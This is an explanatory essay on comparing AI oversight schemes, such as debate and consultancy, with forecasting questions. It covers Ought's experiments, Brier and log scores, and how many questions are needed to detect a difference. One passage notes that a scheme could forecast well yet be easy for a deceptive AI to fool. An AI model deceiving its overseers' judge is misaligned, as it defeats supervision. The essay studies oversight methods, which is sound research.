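# Using yes-or-no forecasting questions to compare oversight schemes: how many questions are enough?

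## Why forecasting questions are used to test ways of judging

A forecasting question asks whether a stated event will happen by a stated date, such as whether a regulator will approve a certain drug by 31 December. The forecaster answers with a probability. At resolution, weeks or months later, the outcome is recorded as yes (1) or no (0). Such questions help identify who forecasts well. They can also help identify which ways of reaching a judgment work well, which matters to people who study how to supervise AI.

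*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem of scalable oversight as supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than humans. Current training methods depend on human feedback, which is of little use once the person giving it can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. An oversight scheme is a fixed procedure by which people, AI models or both reach a judgment that supervisors then use to oversee an AI system. In a debate, for example, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In a consultancy, a single model argues for one answer while the judge questions it.

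Most oversight schemes sound sensible, so researchers have to compare them. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after it, while consultancy left judges' accuracy about the same. When the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, debate seemed to do harm, with accuracy falling from 85% to 79%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people with extra help in judging a model's answers did no better overall than people who just consulted the model. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) complained in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the field had no systematic framework for such comparisons.

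Many oversight schemes split a hard judgment into parts, so the most important comparison is between how reliably people judge each part and how reliably they judge the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that splitting helps only if people judge the parts more reliably, and treats it as an open question whether they can in alignment research.

Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a regulator will approve a drug by 31 December. The forecaster first gives a holistic forecast, a single probability for the whole question, of 0.70. The same forecaster then answers in two steps, giving a 0.80 probability that the company will file its application by the end of March and a 0.75 probability that, if it does, the regulator will approve the drug by the deadline. If a later filing would leave no time for approval, both things must happen, so the decomposed forecast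 is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The two procedures differ by 0.10 even though the person and the facts are the same, and a supervisor needs to know which procedure to trust. The same problem arises when the forecaster is an AI model.

### Tasks with a known answer

Comparing two oversight schemes requires an answer that comes from outside both. A panel's opinion about which forecast looks wiser cannot provide it, because that opinion is another judgment of the kind being tested.

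In an early project, Owain Evans of Oxford University and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a nonprofit research lab, wanted machine-learning systems to predict "slow judgments", the ones people reach only after research, calculation or discussion. Such judgments take a lot of work to collect, and Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* gives the example of five hours for a single data point. The plan was to gather a few slow judgments and many fast ones, and to use the fast ones to help predict the slow ones. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes two tasks built for this purpose. In one, participants judged numerical comparisons, such as whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles, without looking anything up. In the other, they searched the web and judged whether a politician's statement was true.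 On the numerical task, each participant gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it for another minute, and then had three more minutes.

They asked four things of a task:

- A general version of it should be "AI-complete", meaning roughly that a machine would need the full range of human intelligence to do it well.
- Fast judgments should be informative about slow ones, though some questions should be too hard for a quick answer.
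- People should be able to make progress by thinking analytically or by gathering evidence.
- The true answer should be available.

Forecasting questions about politics, business or science fit this list well, except that the true answer arrives late. But a good fit doesn't guarantee a useful experiment. Evans and colleagues collected 18,577 judgments on 2,379 numerical questions and still called their dataset problematic. Slow judgments beat fast ones by less than they had hoped. Half of the participants had answered five questions or fewer, and differences between participants were so hard to separate from noise that the best two-thirds might all have been equally skilled. They put part of the blame on the true-or-false format, which yes-or-no forecasting questions share, because probabilities attached to such answers carried little information. For future work, they suggested richer responses,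 such as numbers or written reviews.

### Ought's turn to forecasting

Ought's main research at the time concerned factored cognition, the idea that many people who each see a small piece of a problem can together do complex thinking. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a set-up in which a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the full review. The judge could ask up to six questions of two experts who had read the whole review, one of whom was honest while the other tried to mislead. Each question then went to a new judge, who saw two conflicting answers and could ask further questions. These trees of questions grew too large to manage. One ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 22 participants, and never produced an answer to the original question.

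Ought (2020) followed with a simpler experiment. It took claims about film reviews, had experts lay out the evidence for each as a small tree, and showed each participant only one step of a tree. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. With cut-offs tuned on the same data, one layer of evidence gave 65% correct verdicts and two layers gave 69%, but Ought could not tell whether the difference was real. The answer key was also a problem, because it consisted of the experts' own confident opinions. In a close reading of 21 wrong verdicts, Ought found eight in which the supposedly true or false claim was open to doubt. Wei Dai, commenting on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups.

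In October 2020, Ought (2020) announced that it had finished its experiments at the end of 2019 and had since built Elicit, a tool for judgmental forecasting, which relies more on human reasoning than on fitting curves to data. Ought gave two reasons for choosing forecasting. First, almost every decision depends on forecasts, so better ones are valuable in themselves. Second, forecasting would be "a proving ground for aligned delegation of thinking". Ought argued that imitating people would probably never take a machine far beyond people, and that learning by trial and error needs quick feedback, which long-range forecasts don't give. Progress would therefore probably require unproven methods such as factored cognition or debate.

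Two years later, in a public question-and-answer session, Ought's *AMA*, the lab was franker about its earlier work. Choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. Ought had to decide whether to break down reasoning about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts, and when an experiment failed, nobody could tell whether the mechanism or the task was at fault. Ought gave this as a reason for building products. By then, Elicit had moved on to searching research literature.

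Slow and scarce feedback is part of what drew the lab Ought to forecasting. Anyone who uses forecasting questions to test ways of judging has to overcome the same difficulty, so it would be a mistake to cite Ought as having found that forecasting is a clean way to measure them.

### What forecasting offers, and what it costs

The first reason to use forecasting questions is that nobody knows the answers yet. When an answer is already known, the experimenter must keep it from the judge. Ought did this by limiting how many characters of text the judge could see. Carro and colleagues chose scientific topics that few people know and recorded what each judge believed beforehand. The risk is greater with AI judges, because the answer may be in their training data. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, avoids this by drawing its questions from live prediction markets, where the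 outcomes have not happened yet.

Better reasoning also improves forecasts on good questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and kept only those on which more research and better judgment should, on average, give a better forecast. The topics range from court cases to hurricanes, and many of the questions divide naturally into steps, as the drug question does.

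Finally, no evaluator has to decide which forecast was wiser. Someone still has to read the resolution rules and look up what happened, and this sometimes goes wrong. Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, has annulled about 8% of its questions. Bosse and colleagues estimate about 4% for theirs, and when an expert checked 100 of their automatic resolutions, four were wrong. Still, looking up whether a regulator approved a drug takes far less judgment than deciding what a critic really thought of a film.

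Ordinary forecasting questions don't test how well an oversight scheme resists deception, because nobody is trying to deceive the judge. A scheme could therefore forecast well and still be easy to fool. The benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues addresses deception by measuring how far a scheme rewards an AI for telling the truth over deceiving the judge.

The obvious drawback is the wait for answers. Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions around the start of October 2025, for events due by the end of December, and resolved them in mid-January. For questions about the next decade, the wait is impractical. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) avoids it by posing 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, a date in the past but later than the training data of the models under test, and by letting the models search only what was already public on that date. The forecasts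 can then be scored immediately. But because the answers already exist, the test depends on the search filter to keep them from the models. The method hardly works with human judges, who read the news and may already know the answers.

The other drawback is that each question gives only one yes-or-no outcome. If the regulator approves the drug, the researcher still does not know whether 0.70 or 0.60 was the better probability. Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes outcomes from many questions to tell a sound 70% forecast from a mistaken 60% one.

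### Two scores

To combine results across many questions, a researcher scores each forecast against its outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The holistic forecast of 0.70 scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if approval is granted and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is not. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 on every question, which is a useful baseline. On Bosse and colleagues' questions, forecasts by the model Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134 and those by the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.179.

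The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and again lower is better. The decomposed forecast of 0.60 scores −ln 0.60 = 0.51 if approval comes. If it does not, the forecast scores −ln 0.40 = 0.92, because it gave that outcome a probability of 0.40. The log score has no upper limit, unlike the Brier score, which never exceeds 1, so a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty. The number of questions needed to detect the same gap between schemes can also depend on which score is used.

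Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For someone who believes 0.70, reporting 0.70 gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 1.00 gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. Cruder measures lack this property or mix in other factors. Trading profit, as *Foresight Arena* notes, also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk. Counting right and wrong answers ignores confidence, which can change the conclusion. In a pilot that Evans presented in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, people judging political statements were right 56% of the time at first and 65% when they had longest to think. Their squared error still tended to get worse, because their confidence had grown faster than their accuracy.

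### Noise, explained with a coin

Explaining how many questions are enough requires four statistical terms, all of which can be illustrated with a biased coin. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and its owner, who doesn't know this, wants to find out whether it is fair. Heads count as 1 and tails as 0.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely single results scatter. Heads is 0.4 above the mean of 0.6 and tails is 0.6 below it, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Its square root, about 0.49, is the typical distance of one flip from the mean. That is nearly five times the bias of 0.10 the owner is looking for.

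The scatter partly cancels over many independent flips. The average of 100 flips has a variance of 0.24 ÷ 100 = 0.0024. The square root of that, 0.049, is the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true value. So the owner will usually see between 55 and 65 heads.

The significance level is the risk of a false alarm that the owner will accept, usually 5%. Suppose the owner decides to call the coin biased if 100 flips give 61 or more heads, or 39 or fewer. A fair coin gives a result that extreme about 3.5% of the time, so the rule stays within the 5% limit.

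Statistical power is the chance that the rule detects a bias of a given size when the bias is real. The 60% coin gives 61 or more heads in only about 46% of such runs, so the owner will miss the bias more often than not. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, takes about 200 flips, or nearly 800 if the coin lands heads 55% of the time.

Ought's film-review experiment used 49 trees, so an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The accuracy gap between one layer of evidence and two was four points, which is compatible with no benefit from the second layer and also with a large one.

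When a researcher compares two oversight schemes, each question is like a coin flip whose result is one scheme's score minus the other's. The edge, which corresponds to the coin's bias, is the expected score difference in favour of the better scheme, averaged over the questions of interest.

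## What a single resolved event says about the forecast behind it

Suppose the right probability of the drug's approval was 0.70. Philosophers dispute whether a one-off event has a right probability, but we have to assume one to do the arithmetic. Scheme A's holistic forecast of 0.70 is then exactly right, and Scheme B's decomposed forecast of 0.60 is ten percentage points too low.

If the regulator approves the drug, A gets a Brier score of 0.09 and B gets (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16, so A does better by 0.07. If the regulator does not, A gets 0.49 and B gets 0.36, so B does better by 0.13. The scheme with the perfect probability therefore gets the worse score 30% of the time, and the margin is almost twice as large as when it gets the better score.

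A's edge is the average of the two cases weighted by how often they occur, which is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01. On any single question, the difference is either 0.06 above that average or 0.14 below it. The variance is therefore 0.7 × 0.06² + 0.3 × 0.14² = 0.0084, and the standard deviation is about 0.092, roughly nine times the edge.

Another way to weigh the outcome is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecast gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave it. An approval yields 0.70 ÷ 0.60 = 1.17 in favour of A. Someone who had thought A and B equally likely to be right would now give A a 54% chance of being right. A refusal yields 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 1.33 in favour of B, so it is slightly stronger evidence, but for the worse forecast. Ten such questions with seven approvals, the number A's forecast implies, give a combined ratio of only 1.24 in favour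 of A.

### Luck and error in one score

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, splits a Brier score into three parts. Write q for the forecast, p for the right probability and X for the outcome (1 or 0). With the signs arranged so that lower is better, the split is:

(X − q)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2q)(X − p) + (q − p)²

Multiplying out the brackets confirms this, since X² = X when X is 0 or 1. The first term is unavoidable uncertainty. It equals the average score of a forecaster who knows p, and it is the same for every forecaster. The second term, luck, is the only one that depends on the outcome, and it averages zero because X averages p. The third term is the penalty for error. For the drug, the terms are as follows.

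| Forecast | Outcome | Unavoidable uncertainty | Luck | Penalty for error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.70 | yes | 0.21 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.09 |
| A: 0.70 | no | 0.21 | +0.28 | 0 | 0.49 |
| B: 0.60 | yes | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| B: 0.60 | no | 0.21 | +0.14 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

A researcher comparing the schemes wants to know the penalty, which is the smallest non-zero number in the table. Because the error is squared, the penalty for being ten percentage points off is only 0.01. Luck affects the score more the further a forecast lies from 0.5, and has no effect at exactly 0.5.

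MacKay uses that last fact to work out how many questions it takes before a worse forecaster is unlikely to beat a perfect one by luck. If the right probability is 0.5 on every question, a perfect forecaster always scores 0.25. A forecaster who is off by ten percentage points scores 0.16 or 0.36 on each question, which averages 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of the average is 0.01, the same as the difference between the two forecasters' expected scores, and the worse forecaster still beats the perfect one about 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, that falls to about 2%.

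A reader's comment on Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* makes the same point by counting events. In the comment's example, every event has a 45% chance of happening, one forecaster always says 45%, and another always says 55%. The second forecaster scores better whenever more than half of the events happen, which has a 45% chance with one question, 24% with 51 and 8% with 201. For the post's own simulation, Metaculus drew probabilities from the full range between 0 and 1 and added random errors to a perfect forecaster's answers. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of tournaments with 50 questions.

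### The best of many contestants

Luck distorts the results more when there are many contestants. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament of 100 questions, with ten at each true probability from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.10. Each contestant had a fixed size of error. One with an error of 0.10, for example, answered 0.10 too high or too low, at random and independently on each question, but never below 0 or above 1. In one-on-one contests, the better forecaster usually won. A perfect forecaster beat one with an error of 0.05 in 73% of tournaments, and one with an error of 0.10 in 87%.

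Aldous then entered 300 contestants, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.30. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the few most accurate contestants never won.

This happens because the top few forecasters give almost the same answers and so get almost the same score, as if they were one contestant. People with errors near 0.10 do worse on average, but their answers vary more, and some happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions. If every true probability is 0.5, a perfect forecaster's 100 scores add up to exactly 25. Contestants with errors of 0.10 average 26 with a standard deviation of 0.98, so an unusually lucky one can finish near 23.

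It is doubtful how far this result applies to real tournaments. As Aldous raised the error of the best contestants from 0 to 0.15, the expected pattern returned, with better forecasters winning more often, though the winners were still less concentrated among the best forecasters than one might guess. Aldous considers the assumption that contestants' errors are independent a more serious weakness. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Aldous also cites research on "superforecasters", picked for their top scores in earlier tournaments, who stayed accurate two years in a row, which would be unlikely if they had mostly been lucky.

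The paradox hardly matters to a researcher who compares two schemes chosen in advance, but it should worry one who tries fifty versions of a prompt on the same hundred questions and reports only the best result.

### Does a one-off event have a right probability?

All of these calculations start from a probability that nobody can observe. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, state the objection using a politician's re-election: either the event has no true probability, or it has one and nobody can ever tell whether a guess of 60% was better than a guess of 40%. Spiegelhalter (2024), in *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, points out that anyone can check a forecast of tomorrow's temperature against a measurement, but no instrument measures the probability of rain.

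In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) illustrate the problem with two imaginary worlds. In one, the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's probability is either 1 or 0. No one could tell the two worlds apart from any record of rainfall.

MacKay's split gives different answers in the two worlds because the division between luck and error depends on what one takes the right probability to be. In the second world, p always equals X, so the first two terms vanish and the entire score is penalty for error. If the drug's fate was fixed in this way and the regulator refused it, the forecast of 0.70 was a large mistake, with no bad luck involved. Its score is 0.49 in either world.

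A probability can be right relative to a body of information. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) works this out for a long series of forecasts. Suppose a weather forecaster may use only certain information, such as the weather up to the day before. The forecasts are valid if they use nothing else and match the observed frequencies in every subset of days that one could pick out with that information. Among Tuesdays that follow two wet days, for instance, the average forecast must match the share of those Tuesdays on which it rains. Any two sets of forecasts that pass this test must become practically identical in the long run. A forecaster who also knows the wind speed will have different valid probabilities, but they will average 40% over the days when the first forecaster says 40%. This holds even in a deterministic world, as long as the forecaster doesn't know the circumstances that determine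 whether it rains.

So 0.70 can be the right probability given what was known about the drug on the day of the forecast. But Dawid's result concerns the long run and would still hold if any finite number of forecasts were changed, so it can't determine the probability for one particular drug. The probability also depends on which cases count as similar. Angelina Jolie wrote that doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, a figure that apparently came from data on women with the same gene mutation. Data on a different group of women would have given a different number. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, accepts this and treats every probability as the output of a method that selects some features of a situation and turns them into a number.

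Some statisticians think the objection proves too much. Gelman (2025), in *Why probability probably doesn't exist*, replied to Spiegelhalter that straight lines and angles don't exist either, and that probability is no more fictitious than other mathematical models. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, adds that Bruno de Finetti meant by this slogan only that probabilities are not properties of the world. De Finetti took them to be degrees of belief that must be consistent with one another. E. T. Jaynes went further, holding that two rational people with the same information should ideally give the same probability.

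### What survives without it

Several of the numbers for the drug can be calculated without a right probability of approval. The score difference and the likelihood ratio depend only on the two forecasts and the outcome. The score difference is 0.07 in A's favor if the drug is approved and 0.13 in B's favor if it is refused. The likelihood ratio can also be interpreted as the return on a bet. Suppose a bookmaker sets odds to match B's 0.60, and a gambler follows A's forecast by putting 70% of a stake on approval and 30% on refusal. Approval multiplies the stake by 1.17, and refusal multiplies it by 0.75.

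The edge equals 0.07p − 0.13(1 − p), or 0.20p − 0.13, which is positive whenever p is above 0.65, the midpoint between the forecasts. A researcher who gathers many questions on which A gives 0.70 and B gives 0.60 can therefore tell which scores better by checking whether more than 65% of them resolve yes. Roth and colleagues build a general method on this kind of comparison. When two models disagree substantially about many cases, a researcher can pick out a large group of cases for which their average predictions also differ. At least one model must then be inconsistent with the observed frequency in that group.

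The questions needn't share the same forecasts, either. Aldous and Bruss point out that unavoidable uncertainty is the same for both forecasters and cancels when one subtracts their scores. Apart from luck, this leaves only the difference between their squared errors. Relative accuracy is therefore measurable even though absolute accuracy isn't, at least without assumptions that are hard to check. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2012) defines the expected score difference given the information available before each event. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) estimates how the average difference changes over a series of events, and makes no unverifiable assumptions about how the outcomes arise.

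We can't calculate the 30% without a value for p, so we can't say how likely A was to lose on that one question or how much of its score was luck.

### Judging the process and judging the result

A few days after American troops killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama called the decision to raid his compound "a 55/45 situation", because nobody could say for certain that bin Laden was there. Since he was there, an adviser who had said 80% beforehand would have earned a Brier score of 0.04, against 0.20 for one who had said 55%. But the likelihood ratio between those two forecasts is only 1.45, so the outcome is weak evidence about which was the better reading of what the advisers knew at the time.

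Höltgen asks whether 0.6 was a better forecast than 0.4 if the event occurs. It was in hindsight, and a scoring rule measures the difference, but Höltgen argues that evaluating policies matters more than evaluating single actions. This argument suits oversight schemes because a supervisor will apply the same procedure to new questions.

When results are scarce, one can inspect a forecaster's method instead, but Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that examining its theory and statistics rules out only the implausible methods. They also calculate that, even if elections were independent and the favourite's true chance were always 0.89, a forecaster who said 0.89 would need 2,588 years to be 95% sure of a better record than one who said 0.85. Berry (2024) disagrees in *It Is Possible to Evaluate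 Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, arguing that other statistical methods work on practical timescales and that forecasts which have survived many elections are probably informative. Part of the disagreement is about how small a difference one wants to detect. Grimmer and colleagues calculate that telling the forecaster who says 0.89 from one who always says 50% would take only 28 years.

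### When one event is strong evidence

A single event can count heavily against a confident forecast that proves wrong. A forecaster writing for the Center for Politics gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning the 2016 election. If a hypothetical rival had given her 70%, her defeat would favour the rival by a likelihood ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.02 = 15. It would take about 18 approvals in a row to favour A over B as strongly. Had Clinton won, the ratio would have been only 0.98 ÷ 0.70 = 1.4 in favour of the confident forecast.

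Statisticians call a version of this reasoning Cournot's principle. Under it, a probability theory is discredited when an event happens that the theory gave a very low probability. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) measures the discredit as 1 divided by that probability. A failed forecast of 98% scores 50, because it gave the actual outcome a probability of 2%, and a failed forecast of 70% scores 3.3. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) notes that the principle, strictly read, gives direct meaning only to very small or very large probabilities. By that standard, one outcome barely tests a forecast of 40%.

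The principle applies only to an event chosen beforehand. If a scheme gives 98% to each of fifty independent events and every forecast is sound, an average of one event will fail to happen, and there is a 64% chance that at least one fails. A failure picked out afterwards is therefore not proof that its forecast was bad.

Resolution errors also matter most for confident forecasts. If 4% of questions are resolved wrongly, as in the expert's check of Bosse and colleagues' questions, and the errors affect yes and no equally, a sound 98% forecast will appear to fail about 6% of the time instead of 2%. The likelihood ratio of 15 then drops to a little over 5, which is a good reason to check the resolution before blaming the forecaster.

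## Brier and log scores as tools for finding a difference

A single outcome gives little evidence of a difference between oversight schemes, so a researcher has to add up score differences over many questions. The number needed depends partly on which score is used.

Both the Brier score and the log score are proper, so no report has a better expected score than the right probability. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". For the Brier score, the proof follows from MacKay's split. Luck averages zero, so with a right probability of p and a forecast of q, the average score is

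p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecast q cannot change p(1 − p). The last term, the squared error (q − p)², is the expected loss from reporting a wrong probability, and it is zero only when q equals p.

The average log score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope as q changes is (q − p) ÷ [q(1 − q)], which is negative below p and positive above it, so the lowest point is again at q = p. Subtracting the average score of a perfect forecast leaves the expected loss:

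p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two probabilities agree, and it grows without limit if q approaches 0 while p does not. For the drug, where the right probability is 0.70 and the forecast is 0.60, the divergence is 0.0216 and the squared error is 0.01. The larger number doesn't make the log score more sensitive, because the log score is also noisier.

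### A tie on any single question

Suppose Scheme A gives the right probability p and Scheme B is off by a small error e. Under the Brier score, A's edge is e². The score difference takes one of two values, depending on the outcome, and these lie 2e apart. A quantity that takes two values a distance d apart, with probabilities p and 1 − p, has a standard deviation of d√(p(1 − p)), so the noise is 2e√(p(1 − p)). Dividing the edge by the noise gives

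e ÷ [2√(p(1 − p))]

Under the log score, the edge is approximately e² ÷ [2p(1 − p)], and the two possible differences are about e ÷ [p(1 − p)] apart, so the noise is about e ÷ √(p(1 − p)). The ratio of edge to noise is therefore approximately the same as under the Brier score. Even for the drug, where an error of ten points is not especially small, the exact ratios are 0.109 for Brier and 0.107 for log.

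The near-tie holds for any number of questions if they all share the same two forecasts, because each total then depends only on how many questions resolve yes. With forecasts of 0.70 and 0.60, A has the better Brier score when more than 65.0% of the questions resolve yes, and the better log score when more than 65.1% do.

For rare events, the cut-offs for the two scores lie further apart in relative terms. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers a map of 10,000 cells, where one forecast gives each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and a rival gives a third of that. If the 0.1% forecast is right, about ten cells should have an earthquake. At least 13 must have one to establish with 95% confidence that this forecast has the better Brier score, and at least 12 for the log score. The Brier comparison therefore succeeds 21% of the time and the log comparison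 30%. If the lower forecast is right, both succeed about 15% of the time.

### Why the scores differ on a mixed set

Real question sets mix questions near 50% with questions about unlikely events. For small errors, the log score difference is roughly the Brier difference divided by 2p(1 − p). Using the log score is therefore much like using the Brier score with each question weighted in proportion to 1 ÷ [p(1 − p)]. That weight is 4 for a 50% question, 11 for a 10% question and 101 for a 1% question. MacKay finds the same factor by comparing how sharply each score worsens near the right probability, which is the same everywhere for the Brier score but rises steeply towards 0 and 1 for the log score.

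This weighting is the most efficient one if A is right on every question. To detect a total that differs from zero, a researcher should weight each noisy measurement by its expected value divided by its variance. For a Brier difference, that is e² ÷ [4e²p(1 − p)], or 1 ÷ [4p(1 − p)]. B's error, e, cancels, so the researcher does not need to know how large it is on each question.

Suppose the correct probability is 50% for half the questions and 10% for the other half. A gives the correct probability for every question, while B gives 60% for the first group and 15% for the second.

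| Questions | Brier edge | Brier variance | Log edge | Log variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, B says 60% | 0.01000 | 0.01000 | 0.02041 | 0.04110 |
| 10%, B says 15% | 0.00250 | 0.00090 | 0.01090 | 0.01926 |
| Average | 0.00625 | 0.00545 | 0.01565 | 0.03018 |

For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent questions needed is about 7.85 times the variance divided by the square of the edge. That gives 1,095 questions with the Brier score and about 970 with the log score, roughly 12% fewer. The rare questions account for 20% of the Brier edge and 35% of the log edge.

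The number of questions saved depends on the direction of B's mistakes. If B said 5% on the rare questions instead of 15%, the comparison would still need 1,095 questions with the Brier score, but only about 850 with the log score. The log score penalizes halving a small probability more than raising it by half.

### The Neyman-Pearson result and its assumptions

A theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 helps to explain the log score's advantage. When two rival hypotheses each give an exact probability to every possible set of outcomes, the test based on their likelihood ratio has the most power of any test with the same false-alarm rate. If the questions are independent, the likelihood ratio for the whole set is the product of the ratios for each question. Its logarithm is the sum of the log score differences, so the most powerful test is based on that sum.

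The theorem assumes that either A's or B's probabilities are exactly right on every question. It applies to a one-sided test, which treats B's probabilities as true unless the outcomes favour A strongly enough, with a cut-off calculated exactly from B's probabilities. The usual test of score differences, which economists call the Diebold-Mariano test, instead assumes that the schemes have equal expected scores, and it estimates the noise from the data. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) argues that the theorem still partly explains why log scores do well in two-sided tests, and that small departures from its assumption reduce power only slightly. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) reports no clear theoretical result on which score gives the most power, only simulations and arguments in favour of scores based on the likelihood.

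The assumption that one scheme is right matters most. If the 50% questions stay as they were, but A says 5% and B says 15% on the 10% questions, which are half the set, both schemes are five points off on that half. The Brier score then favors neither scheme on the 10% questions, and a researcher needs about 2,100 questions to detect A's advantage, which comes entirely from the 50% questions. The log score penalizes A's 5% more than B's 15%, which cancels almost half of A's advantage on the 50% questions. With the log score, the researcher needs about 24,000 questions.

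*Forecaster's Dilemma* also describes a simulation comparing two forecasts that were both wrong, though one was closer to the truth. Because the outcomes were numbers rather than yes or no, the simulation used a version of the Brier score that adds up Brier scores over every possible cut-off. With 100 observations and a true distribution that produced many extreme values, this score identified the better forecast more often than the log score did.

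### Infinite penalties and wrong resolutions

The log score's worst practical problem is that one question can decide the whole comparison. MacKay's department switched to log scores for its football prediction tournaments after 2014, and some players who put 100% on an outcome near the end and were wrong finished with an infinitely bad score.

A finite penalty on one question can also dominate the total score. Suppose one scheme gives 99.9% to an event, the other gives 95%, and the event doesn't happen. The log scores differ by 3.9, as much as A would gain over 181 questions like the drug question. The Brier scores differ by 0.096, as much as A would gain over about ten. If the 99.9% was unjustified, a researcher may well want it to count heavily, but the result would then depend on one event and on whoever resolved it.

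An obvious fix is to set a floor, so that any event that happens is scored as if its forecast probability had been at least, say, 0.001. *AlphaBet* (2026), which concerns training language models to forecast, points out that the log score is then no longer proper. If a forecaster believes an event has a 0.2% chance of happening, reporting 0.2% gives an average penalty of 0.0144. Reporting 0 gives a penalty of 6.91 if the event happens and none otherwise, for an average of 0.0138, so the forecaster does better by claiming certainty. Clamping the forecast itself avoids this, because a report of 0 then becomes 0.001 whichever way the question resolves, and honesty is again at least as good as any other report.

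Resolution errors give forecasters another reason to avoid extreme probabilities. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider questions whose right probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and whose resolutions are wrong at a constant rate η. A forecaster who reports the right probabilities averages a log score of 0.5 + η. One who raises every forecast below t to t, and lowers every forecast above 1 − t to 1 − t, can do better, and the best choice is t = 2η ÷ (1 + 2η). If 4% of resolutions are wrong, as in Bosse and colleagues' questions, the best limits are 7.4% and 92.6%. Using them improves the average score by 0.003, about a seventh of A's edge on the drug question. A scheme could therefore gain a small edge just by avoiding extreme forecasts.

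Under any proper score, including the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability that the question will be recorded as yes. This differs from the probability of the event if some resolutions are wrong. With a 4% error rate, forecasting the event itself worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.04² = 0.0016. Under the log score, the expected loss from doing so grows without limit as the forecast approaches 0 or 1.

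### How the Brier score neglects rare events

Paleka and colleagues also criticize the Brier score with an example in which moderate skill on coin-flip questions counts for more than perfect foresight about rare events. A set contains 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who gives every question its correct base rate averages 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second. One who predicts the rare events perfectly but still says 50% on the coin flips averages 0.125 overall. Another who still says 5% for the rare events but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, a clearly better score.

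The log score ranks the two forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but with a smaller gap. If the second forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.15 on the coin-flip questions by correctly saying either 82% or 18% on each, the average log scores are 0.347 for the first forecaster and 0.338 for the second. Moderate skill on the coin flips improves the Brier score about twice as much as perfect skill on the rare events does, but improves the log score only about 9% more.

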